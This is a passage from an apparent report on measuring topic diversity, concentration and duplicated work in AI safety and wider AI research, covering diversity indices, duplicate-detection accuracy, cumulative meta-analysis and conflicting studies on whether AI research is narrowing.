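The Rao-Stirling index is 2 × (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.468, which gives an effective number of 1.9. Two of the field's three topics are so close that, even before considering balance, the field has little more than two topics' worth of diversity. If an analyst merges those two, the index becomes 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.432 and the effective number 1.8, whereas the effective number from the HHI falls from 2.9 to 1.9. Merging has a small effect on the Rao-Stirling index because the index already treated the two topics as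 nearly the same.

(An equal division of the papers among the three topics would lower the index to 0.444, since it would move papers from interpretability to the two similar topics. That seems sensible, but it conflicts with one of Stirling's own requirements, that diversity should be highest when all categories are equally large. The Rao-Stirling index is guaranteed to meet that requirement only if all the distances are the same.)

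Accounting for the distance between topics also makes the tracker's effective number depend less on the taxonomy. Suppose adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards are at distance 0.2 from one another and every other pair of topics is at distance 1. Merging the three then lowers the effective number from 4.5 to 4.2, compared with a drop from 6.1 to 4.2 when the index ignores distance. If interpretability is instead split into five parts at distance 0.2 from one another, with every other pair at distance 1, the effective number rises from 6.1 to 6.6, compared with a rise to 10.0 when the index ignores distance.

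Weitzman's measure uses distances alone. For a set of topics *S*, it is

*W*(*S*) = the largest value, over all topics *i* in *S*, of *W*(*S* without *i*) + the distance from *i* to its nearest remaining topic

The calculation removes one topic at a time and adds up the distances, using the order of removal that gives the largest total. If a single topic counts as 0, the invented field has a value of 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, and it would have the same value if interpretability had 98 of the 100 papers. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) point out in *A narrowing of AI research?* that an extremely concentrated field can score highly on this measure if it has a tail of very unusual small topics. The measure describes the range of ideas still being studied in a field, but it can't detect concentration.

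### Where the distances come from

The Rao-Stirling index depends less on the taxonomy, but it requires someone to choose the distances between topics. If red-teaming, adversarial robustness and safeguards were at distance 0.7 from one another instead of 0.2, merging them would lower the tracker's effective number from 5.4 to 4.2, so most of the original dependence on the taxonomy would return.

The choice of similarity values can also reverse a comparison. Leinster and Cobbold give an example from a survey of six butterfly species in an Ecuadorian rainforest. If all the species are treated as completely different, the effective number of species (at order 2) is 3.7 in the canopy and 3.2 in the understorey. If species of the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the figures are 2.4 and 2.8, and the understorey becomes more diverse because most of the canopy's butterflies belong to one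 genus.

Leinster and Cobbold admit that 0.5 is arbitrary, but argue that ignoring similarity amounts to choosing 0, which is also arbitrary and throws away information. They also see the freedom to choose as an advantage, because diversity depends on which characteristics one cares about. That seems right for research. A funder worried that one failed method would ruin many projects should treat topics as close when they use similar methods, while a funder worried about leaving some danger unstudied should treat them as close when they address the same danger. They could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same papers.

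Klinger and colleagues, who studied AI research as a whole, calculated distances between topics from how often they appear together in the same article, and repeated their analysis with several distance formulas. That approach can't work with the tracker's published topics, because each paper has only one. Distances could instead be calculated from the average embedding of each topic's papers, but models trained only on text tend to place all scientific papers close together. If every pair of different topics had a similarity of 0.8, the tracker's effective number would be 1.2. Merging the three attack and defence topics would barely change that number, but most real changes in the field would barely change it either.

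Even accurate distances between pairs can miss how much a larger group overlaps. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, gives an example with three equally large industries, each employing people in three occupations. Either all three industries share one occupation, or each pair shares a different one. In both cases, any two industries have one occupation in common out of the five they employ between them, so the Rao-Stirling index is 4/15. But the three industries together employ seven occupations in the first case and six in the second. van Dam's alternative measure compares the whole set of occupations and gives effective numbers of 2.08 and 1.89. The same could happen with research topics and methods, although using van Dam's measure would require a list of the methods in each paper.

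### Why market thresholds don't apply

American competition authorities also use the HHI, so their threshold is one possible benchmark. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* calculates the index from percentages instead of fractions, which gives a scale up to 10,000. It treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The tracker's HHI is 1,639 on that scale, just below the threshold. Merging red-teaming with adversarial robustness would raise it to 1,953, and Silva's counts give 2,040.

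These comparisons mean very little. The authorities want to know whether a merger of companies, which leaves customers with one fewer competitor to choose from, may substantially lessen competition. An analyst who merges two topics changes only how the research is classified. Topics don't set prices, and the evidence may justify a high share for one topic.

The threshold is also a policy choice, even for markets. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the authorities' 2010 guidelines presumed a merger illegal if it left the HHI above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200. The 2023 guidelines lowered the 2,500 threshold to 1,800. With the three attack and defence topics merged, the tracker's HHI of 2,382 would fall between these two thresholds.

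In research, the closest equivalent of a company is probably a laboratory or a funder, because both make decisions. The tracker's papers credit Open Philanthropy 120 times and the next most common philanthropic funder 10 times. An HHI for funders would measure how far the field depends on the judgement of a few organisations, which is closer to what the authorities worry about, but it would still need its own threshold.

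### Reporting an index

A recent experiment on news reading shows how to report concentration well. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 37,561 readers of The Washington Post to ordinary search results or the same results with an AI-generated answer above them, then measured whether the topics people read about became more concentrated. For all readers together, the effective number of topics was 44.4 without AI answers and 46.4 with them (95% confidence interval for the increase, 1.5 to 2.6). The Gini coefficient also indicated less concentration, and the results held with a different topic model.

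Lee and colleagues also reported figures for individual readers, whose average effective number was only 4.6 without AI answers and 5.6 with them. The distinction between individuals and the group also matters in research, since a field can be diverse even if each laboratory works on only one topic. Anyone reporting the index therefore has to state whose papers were counted, as well as the corpus, the taxonomy and the order of the index.

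Uncertainty is easy to underestimate. If one treats the tracker's papers as a random sample from a larger body of similar work, the standard error of the HHI is approximately

2 × √((*p*₁³ + *p*₂³ + … + *p*ₙ³ − HHI²) / number of papers) = 0.004

which gives a 95% range of about 5.8 to 6.4 for the effective number. The range is narrow because it covers only chance variation in which papers appear. It leaves out any mistakes the language model made in sorting them. It also leaves out the choice of taxonomy, which moved the result from 4.2 to 10.0. Small samples cause a further problem in comparisons between years, because they tend to miss rare topics.

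An adequate report of the tracker's concentration could still be short. It would name the conferences, years and 17 topics, then give the effective number of topics at orders 1 and 2, the sampling range, and the results with the three attack and defence topics merged and with interpretability split.

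## Detecting papers that repeat one another

Topic shares can't show how much of a field's work is redundant, because two papers can share a topic without repeating each other. About one in six pairs of the tracker's papers shares a topic, and anywhere from none to all of those pairs could be duplicates.

Comparing papers two at a time can miss redundancy. Suppose a paper makes three claims, and three earlier papers each established one of them. No single earlier paper matches it closely, but it adds little beyond putting the claims in one place. The order of publication also matters, since only the later of two matching papers can be redundant.

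### What counts as repetition

Copied text is the easiest kind of repetition to define. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to check a paper against earlier work and reports a passage as copied only if at least 30 consecutive words match. But copying is a poor guide to redundancy. An author can copy a standard description of a dataset into a paper full of new results, or duplicate a whole paper but reword it so thoroughly that no passage matches.

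Two papers can also report the same experiment, or support the same claim with different experiments. If one team finds signs of deception in a model's behaviour and another finds them in its internal computations, the second paper adds a different kind of evidence. A detector that compares only claims would not distinguish it from a paper that just repeated the first team's test.

Sometimes two groups make the same discovery before either could have learned of the other's work. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, traces the study of such discoveries to a 1961 paper by the sociologist Robert Merton, who called them multiples. Multiples may be a sign of crowding, but neither group ignored existing work, so better literature searches wouldn't have prevented them.

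Other researchers repeat a study on purpose. Drug regulators typically request two late-stage trials of a new treatment, and *Redundant trials can be prevented* (Kim and Hasford, 2020) describes this as the only sanctioned form of exact duplication in clinical trials. Replication can change the answer. In one example from *Accumulating Research*, a review of how medical evidence builds up, studies from before 2000 suggested that one method of fixing a broken upper arm led to more repeat operations. Later studies found a difference in the same direction, but it was no longer statistically significant. Whether a repeated experiment is wasteful therefore depends on how certain the original result was, which can't be determined by comparing the two texts.

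### Comparing embeddings, claims and expert opinions

The fastest method is to calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings and flag the pairs above a threshold. This finds papers on the same subject, whether or not they agree. An abstract reporting that an unlearning method removes dangerous knowledge and one reporting that it doesn't may share nearly every word. A model trained on citations, such as SPECTER, also tends to place them close together because a refutation normally cites its target. The method can also miss papers that describe the same idea in different words, such as "sandbagging" and "strategic underperformance". Raising the threshold removes some false matches but misses more of these reworded papers.

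A language model can instead compare what papers claim. For *More of the same?* (2026), a study of whether scientific papers are losing originality, one model summarized the opening of each passage as a single idea in at most 20 words. A second model was given only the summaries, in pairs, and labelled each pair same, similar, different or uncertain. "Same" required nearly equivalent propositions, and even "similar" required more than a shared subject.

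This can separate opposite findings if the summaries preserve them. But 20 words leave little room for the model, the data, and the effect size, so two papers that test the same claim on different models could easily end up with the same summary.

Comparing papers part by part shows more precisely what they repeat. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared 1,136 papers from 2026 on automated research with the nearest earlier papers in its corpus. For 37% of them, an earlier paper had already stated the motivation, and for 19%, the problem. Only about 3% had a proposed approach that appeared in an earlier paper, and about 3% had a research plan that did. An embedding of the whole abstract mixes these parts, so it could make papers that share a motivation but not a method look more redundant than they are. Both 3% figures include groups continuing their own earlier work.

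Experts can notice what both methods miss, but they are slow and often disagree. At one minute per pair, comparing every pair among the tracker's 999 papers from 2026 would take over 8,300 hours. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) collected 6,410 conference submissions with reviewers' ratings to build a benchmark of novelty judgements, but discarded 45% of them because reviewers' novelty ratings for the same paper differed by more than a point.

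### How accurate the detectors are

*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) tests novelty-scoring systems without relying on such ratings. Liu and Zhai built a pool of earlier work for each AI paper in their test. They then added material that should make the paper look less novel, such as a copy of the paper itself, and checked whether each system lowered the paper's novelty score. For four of the ten systems, the table shows the share of papers whose score fell.

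| Material added to the pool | Distance to nearest embedding | NovaScore | AI Scientist judge | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 100% | 73% | 70% | 28% |
| A paraphrase | 99% | 49% | 73% | 26% |
| All its claims, reworded, in one paper | 79% | 51% | 59% | 23% |
| A quarter of its claims, reworded and spread over several papers | 66% | 43% | 50% | 24% |

(NovaScore uses a language model to split papers into claims before comparing them. The last two systems have a language model judge a paper after retrieving related work. The AI Scientist judge was tested on fewer papers. A score that moved at random would fall half the time, but no movement counts as a failure, so a system can do worse than 50%.)

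The simplest system, which measures only the distance to the nearest embedding, was almost perfect at finding copies and paraphrases. It was much less reliable when the overlapping claims came from several papers.

OpenNovelty did much better on that harder task. On 100 papers from two research areas, it caught every exact copy, 96–100% of paraphrases and 76–78% of cases where the claims were spread over several papers. It also raised no false alarms on 99 papers whose pools Liu and Zhai had left unchanged.

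Real overlap is harder to detect than planted overlap. Liu and Zhai found 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. When they added the named work to the pool, the nearest-embedding score fell in only 25% of cases, because it changes only if the added work becomes the closest one. NovaScore fell in 24% of cases but rose just as often, so its falls were noise. They didn't run OpenNovelty on these cases, and their benchmark has no test for papers with opposite findings.

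Language models have done very badly at rating novelty. Schopf and Färber gave seven models summaries of 277 research ideas, with related papers for each, and asked for scores from 1 to 5. The best model, GPT-5, got an F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 17.2 out of 100, averaged across the five scores. Choosing scores at random would average about 18.5 on the same ideas. GPT-5's ratings were off by 0.93 points on average, whereas answering 3 every time would have been off by 0.86. None of the models identified any of the 15 ideas that the benchmark classed as not novel.

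The reviewers' ratings may be part of the problem. Liu and Zhai examined ratings from the same two years of ICLR and found that RAG-Novelty's scores correlated at 0.69 with reviewers' ratings of technical novelty. When they replaced the literature it had retrieved for each paper with literature for another paper chosen at random, the correlation was still 0.68. The correlation disappeared among accepted papers. They concluded that reviewers' novelty ratings are hard to separate from judgements of a paper's overall quality.

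Language models also did poorly in other tests of judging research. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared language models' ratings of research ideas with 25,139 expert ratings, and no model's correlation with the experts exceeded 0.35 on any dimension. *NovBench* (2026), which uses 1,684 pairs of papers and reviews, found that models had a limited understanding of novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that language models consistently rated AI-generated research questions as highly novel, but human experts disagreed.

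A detector that tends to call things novel would miss duplicates. But deciding whether two given papers make the same claim is a different task from rating an idea's novelty, and it may be considerably easier. These results are a good reason not to count redundant papers by asking a model how original each one is. They are weaker evidence against comparing papers in pairs, and they may not hold for newer models.

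### Why most flagged pairs would be wrong

A detector can be accurate on a benchmark and still produce mostly false matches, because very few pairs of papers in a field are duplicates. The tracker's 999 safety papers from 2026 form 999 × 998 / 2 = 498,501 pairs. If 50 of these pairs are duplicates, a detector that finds 80% of the duplicates and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other pairs would produce 40 correct matches and about 498 false ones.

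| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate pairs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other pairs | 498 | 497,953 | 498,451 |
| **Total** | **538** | **497,963** | **498,501** |

Only 40 of the roughly 540 flagged pairs, or 7%, are duplicates. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one pair in 12,500. Liu and Zhai's 99 controls are far too few to show an error rate that low, because a system that raised a false alarm on 3% of papers would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 99.

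The number of flags is also a bad measure of change over time. The tracker's 101 papers from 2023 form only 5,050 pairs, so the same detector would produce about five false flags. The number of papers rose tenfold by 2026, so the number of false flags would rise a hundredfold even if researchers repeated each other no more than before.

The detector would still be useful for finding duplicates, since a person could check every flagged pair in about 90 hours, at ten minutes each. The ten missed duplicates are harder to find because they are among nearly 498,000 unflagged pairs, and a random sample of 1,000 of those pairs would almost certainly contain none. Planting duplicates, as Liu and Zhai did, is a better way to estimate how many a detector misses, although planted duplicates may be easier to find than real ones.

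Comparing each paper only with its 20 nearest neighbours would leave fewer than 20,000 pairs to check and, at the same error rate, produce at most 20 false flags. But in Liu and Zhai's real cases, the paper that the reviewer had named was among the 20 nearest only a little over half the time. If the same were true here, about 25 of the 50 duplicates would remain among the pairs and the detector would find 20 of them, so about half of its flags would be right. In practice the share of correct flags would probably be lower, because a detector is most likely to confuse a paper with its nearest neighbours.

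Huang's search for simultaneous discoveries at ICLR compared papers submitted between 2017 and 2025, using embeddings learned from citations instead of text. It found 483,809 same-year pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9. Some were obviously unrelated, including a pair with a similarity of 0.999 in which one paper was about embedding networks and the other about least-squares regression.

A pair passed Huang's next check if neither paper cited the other and at least 20% of the less-cited paper's citations came from works that cited both. 975 pairs, or 0.20%, passed. Removing pairs with a shared author, too few citations or no clear topic left 162, of which 115 passed.

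Even the pairs that passed the check may not be simultaneous discoveries. Huang presents only one pair as confirmed within a single topic. One paper is about the lengths that matter when a robot fits objects together, and the other is a benchmark for safe manipulation by robot hands. Judging by their titles, these are different contributions. The check shows that later researchers cited two papers together, which they might also do when the papers complement each other.

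Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics, perhaps because researchers see each other's preprints early and cite them. But the check excludes any pair in which one paper cites the other, even if the two groups reached the same result independently, so the true rate may be higher.

### When a question is settled

Medical researchers have a firmer test of redundancy, because they can calculate when the existing trials had already answered a question. In a cumulative meta-analysis, they arrange the trials by date and recalculate the combined result after each one. A common method weights each trial by its precision:

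combined effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights, where weight = 1 / (standard error)²

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 / √(sum of weights) on either side of the estimate. Suppose every trial of a drug finds an odds ratio of 0.5, meaning that the drug halves the odds of a bad outcome. The calculation uses the logarithms of odds ratios, and each trial has a standard error of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale.

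| Trials so far | Combined odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.19–1.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.31–0.82 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.39–0.64 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.44–0.57 |

After one trial, the drug might still be harmful. After four, the interval excludes 1, which would mean no effect. The last 48 trials make the estimate more precise, but few doctors would treat patients differently because of them. (Checking after every trial gives chance more opportunities to produce a significant result, so a careful analysis needs a stricter standard than a single test.)

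The best-known example concerns aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. Kim and Hasford summarise the analysis by Fergusson and colleagues (2005), which covered 64 trials conducted between 1987 and 2002. The odds ratio for needing a blood transfusion had settled at 0.25 by the twelfth trial, published in 1992. Researchers still ran 52 more trials. On average, trial reports cited only 20% of the relevant earlier trials, and only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest trial.

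Kim and Hasford also summarize an analysis by Lau and colleagues (1992), which found the same pattern for streptokinase, a treatment for heart attacks. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that it reduced deaths. Another 25 trials with 34,542 patients barely changed the estimate.

Trials can settle a drug's effect on one outcome without settling its effect on another. *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses* accepts that the later aprotinin trials were probably unnecessary for establishing the drug's effect on blood loss, but not its effect on deaths. The BART trial, which came after them, found 53% more deaths with aprotinin than with alternative drugs (95% confidence interval, 6% to 122%). Earlier meta-analyses of trials had found no sign of extra deaths, so repeating small trials hadn't settled whether aprotinin increased them.

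Researchers in other areas of medicine also often fail to cite earlier trials. Robinson and Goodman, in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (2011), studied 1,523 trials from 227 meta-analyses. They counted only earlier trials that were more than a year older, so that researchers had time to learn of them. The median report cited 21% of these. Among the 1,101 trials with at least five earlier trials to cite, 23% cited none and another 23% cited one. The median number cited was two, regardless of how many earlier trials there were.

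Robinson and Goodman couldn't determine why authors left trials out, and some authors may have considered trials that they didn't cite. Citation practice has since improved. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* found that the share of trials citing a systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007–2008 to 71.8% from 2020 onward. But researchers may cite a review without acting on it. According to Kim and Hasford, researchers published 136 more trials on preventing pain from injections of the anaesthetic propofol after a review in 2000 questioned the need for them.

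### Why AI safety has no equivalent test

A cumulative meta-analysis needs studies that measure the same outcome in comparable ways. The aprotinin trials all recorded whether patients needed a transfusion. Papers on defending models against jailbreaks might all report the share of attacks that succeed, but this share depends on the model, the harmful requests, the attacks and the rule for what counts as success. If two papers differ in all of these, their combined percentage has no clear meaning.

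The effect can also change. Aprotinin's effect on bleeding should stay much the same from year to year, whereas a defence that stops every known attack may fail against one invented a month later. Repeating an old test on a new model may therefore answer a new question. Many interpretability papers have no comparable outcome, because they mainly describe how a network performs a task.

Safety researchers also rarely measure the outcome that matters most. They can't run trials to see which training method prevents a catastrophe, so they measure substitutes, such as how often a model deceives a tester. Blood loss was a substitute in the aprotinin research too, and measuring it did not reveal the risk of death. A long series of consistent results on one benchmark could settle what happens on that benchmark without showing whether a training method prevents a catastrophe.

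A cumulative analysis may still be possible for narrow questions. If several teams tested the same kind of monitor on SHADE-Arena with the same models and scoring rules, someone could combine their results and see when further tests stopped changing the estimate.

None of the maps of AI safety research discussed so far measures duplicated work. Juric and colleagues warned about reinvention without measuring how common it is, and Huang's figures cover ICLR as a whole, without separating out safety papers. A credible count would probably have to combine several methods. Embeddings could select each paper's nearest neighbours, a language model could compare their claims, and experts could read the flagged pairs and decide whether the later paper added useful evidence. The corpus would also have to include forum posts and preprints.

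## Why studies disagree about whether AI research is narrowing

Most of the tracker's safety papers are too recent to show how these measures change over time. Researchers have followed AI research as a whole for much longer, and they disagree about whether it is narrowing, mostly because they measured it in different ways.

### An early answer: diversity stopped rising

Klinger and colleagues first posted their study in 2020, before chatbots changed the field. They downloaded all 1.84 million articles on arXiv up to August 2020 and treated four AI and machine learning categories as the core of the field. They then identified terms that were unusually common in the core and added articles from other categories that used those terms heavily.

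A topic model divided these papers into 750 topics. Klinger and colleagues removed 193 of them, chiefly topics that appeared in more than 10% of papers. Most were strings of stock academic words, such as "found initial investigated analyzed investigation". But the 10% cutoff is risky in a study of concentration, because it would also remove a genuine topic that became common enough.

They calculated three kinds of index, each with three settings. To measure balance, they used entropy and two versions of the HHI, one counting only each paper's main topic. For Weitzman's measure and the Rao-Stirling index, they mainly varied how they calculated the distance between topics.

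Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman's measure, which ignores the size of topics, mostly rose and levelled off earlier. These results show that diversity stagnated, which is a weaker claim than saying AI research narrowed. They also don't show how large the changes were, because Klinger and colleagues rescaled each series to its own average and spread to compare their shapes.

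They repeated the analysis in three ways, with 20 runs of each:

- choosing AI papers partly by citations instead of by terms alone
- using LDA on a sample of 50,000 papers
- using LDA on 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020

Each run used a random number of topics between 200 and 400. Most results again showed diversity rising in the mid-2010s and then stagnating, and some showed a decline. Sampling the same number of papers from each year matters most, because 60% of the AI papers date from after 2018. A topic model fitted to all the papers might divide recent subjects finely and lump older ones together, which would make recent years look more diverse.

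Klinger and colleagues also compared papers that had a company author with papers from universities and other organisations. For each of nine diversity indices, they drew 1,000 papers at random from each group, 30 times. The company papers were less diverse on average on all nine. Companies concentrated on subjects such as language, computer vision, recommendation systems and adversarial examples. Universities did relatively more work on medicine, ethics and law.

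The comparison of individual organisations is less convincing. It covered 188 organisations from 2018 to 2020 and adjusted for how much each published. Companies generally appeared narrower, but only five of the 18 estimates differ from zero at the 5% level, based on the reported t-values. Some of the narrowest organisations were leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, although these estimates were also very uncertain.

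Papers with a company author averaged 26 citations, compared with 14 for other papers. Klinger and colleagues therefore suspected that companies were steering other researchers towards their own narrower interests, but did not test this.

### Thirty years of journals and conferences

In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. The Gini coefficient of the topics' shares fell until about 2012 and then rose. Zhou and colleagues suggest that deep learning had begun to overshadow other topics, and say the result is consistent with Klinger and colleagues' finding.

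Both studies suggest that AI research was no longer becoming more diverse by the late 2010s. But from 2012 to 2017, Zhou and colleagues found topics becoming less equal, while Klinger and colleagues found diversity rising.

A likely explanation is that more researchers in computer vision, language and robotics began posting their work to arXiv. Only 6% of Klinger and colleagues' AI papers date from before 2013. The newcomers would have made arXiv look more diverse even if the subjects they studied had not changed. Journals and conferences had already been publishing that work.

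### Are papers becoming more alike?

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, avoided topics altogether. They took the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines, including 440,000 in computer science, and calculated how often each paper used terms from a list based on Wikipedia's page titles and section headings. They then measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between random pairs of papers. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of each term in two papers, and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, then

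Jensen-Shannon distance = √(*H*(*M*) − (*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*))/2)

where *H* is Shannon entropy in bits. The distance is 0 if two papers use the same terms equally often and 1 if they have no terms in common. Suppose one paper uses only "reward" and "robot", equally often, and another uses only "reward" and "language", equally often. Each paper has an entropy of 1 bit and their average has 1.5 bits, so the distance is √0.5, or 0.71.

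Bekkerman and colleagues define topic diversity as the average distance between papers in 100,000 random pairs from each year. This is equivalent to a Rao-Stirling index that treats every paper as its own topic.

In computer science, the average distance fell almost linearly over the decade, by 0.016. Even a fall this small can reflect a large relative increase in overlap, because two random papers share so few terms that the distance between them is usually about 0.98. If the shared terms are equally frequent in both papers, a distance of 0.98 means that they make up 4% of each paper's terms, and a distance of 0.964 means 7%.

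Most of the fall came before 2022, and it slowed slightly afterwards, so AI writing tools probably didn't cause it. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall to computer scientists converging on deep learning and generative AI.

Bekkerman and colleagues' results for health and life sciences show that standard wording can distort this kind of measure. The average distance fell there too, and fell faster after 2022, as one would expect if language models were making research more uniform. But most of the decline vanished when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases. Many of the shared terms came from standard statements about licences, data availability and authors' contributions, which had become more uniform across biomedical papers.

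They suspect that the small remaining decline comes from stock phrases they missed. In health sciences, there was some evidence that the decline had accelerated after 2022, but it disappeared when they left out 2025. The filter may also have hidden some real convergence, because the 105 filtered phrases included "study design" and "statistical analysis".

Bekkerman and colleagues did not filter the computer science papers, which may have a similar problem. "Neural information processing systems", the full name of the NeurIPS conference, rose from the 107th most common term in 2015 to the 15th in 2025. "Association for computational linguistics" rose from 519th to 86th. Such names appear mainly in reference lists, whose average length in computer science rose from 682 to 1,261 words. Some of the apparent convergence may therefore come from longer reference lists that name the same conferences.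 Repeating the analysis without reference lists would help test this.

### Consolidation at conferences

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) assigned keywords to 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. It found that researchers were concentrating on fewer dominant themes, most clearly at ACL, the main conference on language processing. The number of ACL papers with the keyword "large language models" rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, about 10% of that year's papers. Machine translation, the leading topic there in 2019, stopped growing.

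New topics also appeared within the dominant one. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before answering, grew from one paper across the five conferences in 2023 to 97 in 2025. Older subjects such as reinforcement learning lost share at NeurIPS, the largest of the five, but still accounted for many papers.

Khanbayov and Kurban don't report a concentration index, and their labels would make one hard to interpret. The exact label "large language models" covers about 1,300 papers from 2025, or 6.5% of the total, but 3,720 papers, or 19%, have a keyword that contains "language model".

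They also tested whether a topic's early growth predicts a later surge, which would help funders anticipate crowding. Using rules set on data up to 2021, they flagged 71 topics in 2022 that were new, growing quickly and present at several conferences. Only 19 of these (27%) had at least tripled by 2025, though that was about twice the rate among all the topics they monitored.

### A claim that AI research is broadening

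By contrast, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Paper Espresso* that AI research is "broadening, not converging". Their system collects preprints that users of the AI platform Hugging Face have recommended, about 2–3% of arXiv's monthly submissions. A language model invents two or three topic labels for each paper.

Between May 2023 and April 2026, the system processed 13,388 papers. The entropy of the monthly labels stayed around 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics. It ranged from 6.9 to 8.6 bits, or about 120 to 390 topics. New labels kept appearing, up to 408 a month.

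But stable entropy suggests that diversity has stayed about the same, not that it has increased. The steady appearance of new labels isn't strong evidence of broadening either, because a language model without a fixed list of topics can keep producing new names for old subjects. Du and colleagues note that the model treated "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" as different topics.

They also had a language model merge each month's labels into 15–20 broader topics, so the effective number of topics can't exceed 20, compared with about 240 for the original labels. The five largest merged topics appear to cover 56% of the papers, though the true figure is probably lower because a paper with several labels can count towards more than one topic. Someone who saw only the 56% figure might reasonably call the field concentrated.

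### How these findings fit together

| Study | Papers | Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues | AI papers on arXiv | Up to August 2020 | Nine indices of topic diversity | Mostly rising after 2012, then level from 2017 |
| Zhou and colleagues | AI journals and conferences | 1990–2021 | Inequality among 150 topics | Falling until about 2012, then rising |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | Computer science on arXiv | 2015–2025 | Distance between papers | Falling steadily |
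| Khanbayov and Kurban | Five AI conferences | 2017–2025 | Papers per keyword | Concentrating on language models |
| Du and colleagues | Recommended AI preprints | 2023–2026 | Entropy of free-form labels | Level |

Papers can become more alike while topics stay equally balanced. Suppose a field has ten topics of equal size, and the distance between every two topics falls from 1 to 0.8 because researchers on all ten start using language models. The HHI stays at 0.1, so the effective number of topics calculated from it stays at 10. The Rao-Stirling index falls from 0.9 to 0.72, so the effective number calculated from it falls from 10 to 3.6.

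Something like this seems to have happened in AI. Khanbayov and Kurban found no papers on language models before 2020 at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, but language models have since become one of its ten largest topics. Computer vision remains a large subject, but its researchers now share more methods and vocabulary with language researchers.

The choice of labels can also hide a common subject. If nearly every paper involves a language model, an open-ended labelling system may stop recording this and instead label each paper by what distinguishes it. Entropy could then stay high even though the papers have more in common than before. A fixed list of topics, by contrast, misses some of the field's new variety because it puts new subjects into old categories.

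Klinger and colleagues' data also end almost three years before Du and colleagues' begin, so the two studies can't directly contradict each other. Du and colleagues' data start after ChatGPT's release, when the move towards language models was already under way.

Finally, recommended preprints may be unusually varied. Du and colleagues found that papers with the most unusual combinations of topics received twice as many recommendations as those with conventional combinations. If users prefer novelty, recommended papers could stay diverse while the rest of the field converged.

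Together, the studies give strong evidence that much of AI research has reorganised around language models. The evidence that papers have become more alike in general is weaker, mainly because of the reference lists. The claim that AI research is broadening has the least support, because the entropy it relies on was flat.

### Why sample size matters

A small sample will usually miss rare topics, so a growing field can seem to broaden even if the mix of work stays the same. The table shows how many of the tracker's 17 topics we would expect to find in random samples from all its safety papers, where each sample has as many papers as a particular year.

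| Year with this many papers | Papers drawn | Expected number of topics |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 5.2 |
| 2020 | 26 | 8.1 |
| 2022 | 48 | 9.8 |
| 2023 | 101 | 11.9 |
| 2024 | 370 | 14.8 |
| 2026 | 999 | 16.4 |

The number of topics would appear to triple between 2019 and 2026 even if researchers' preferences had not changed at all.

Indices that give little weight to rare topics also depend on sample size, though less so. Random samples of nine papers would have an average HHI of 0.26, equivalent to 3.9 topics, while the full set has an HHI of 0.164, equivalent to 6.1 topics. Random samples of 101 papers would average 0.172, equivalent to 5.8 topics.

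Ecologists have the same problem when they count species in samples of different sizes, and they deal with it through rarefaction, which compares samples of equal size. An analyst draws the same number of papers from each year, calculates the index, repeats this many times and averages the results. For the number of topics, a formula gives the average directly:

expected topics = sum over all topics of [1 − *C*(*N* − *N*ᵢ, *n*) / *C*(*N*, *n*)]

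Here, *N* is the number of papers in the year, *N*ᵢ is the number on topic *i*, *n* is the sample size, and *C*(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* papers from *a*. The fraction is the probability that the sample misses topic *i*. Klinger and colleagues used the same principle when they drew 1,000 papers from companies and 1,000 from other organisations.

Sample size also makes Du and colleagues' results harder to interpret. Their monthly sample grew from 259 papers in May 2023 to a peak of 923 in October 2025. Larger samples include more rare labels, so entropy should have risen if the mix of research had stayed the same. Research may therefore have narrowed slightly even though entropy was stable.

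Du and colleagues also report that a typical topic takes eight months to reach its largest monthly share but only one month to lose half of it. Chance could produce much of this pattern, because they include topics with as few as 15 papers in total. If a topic normally gets one paper a month and happens to get three, that month becomes its peak, and the return to normal looks like a rapid decline.

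The average distance between random pairs, which Bekkerman and colleagues used, doesn't have this bias. A larger sample makes it more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it.

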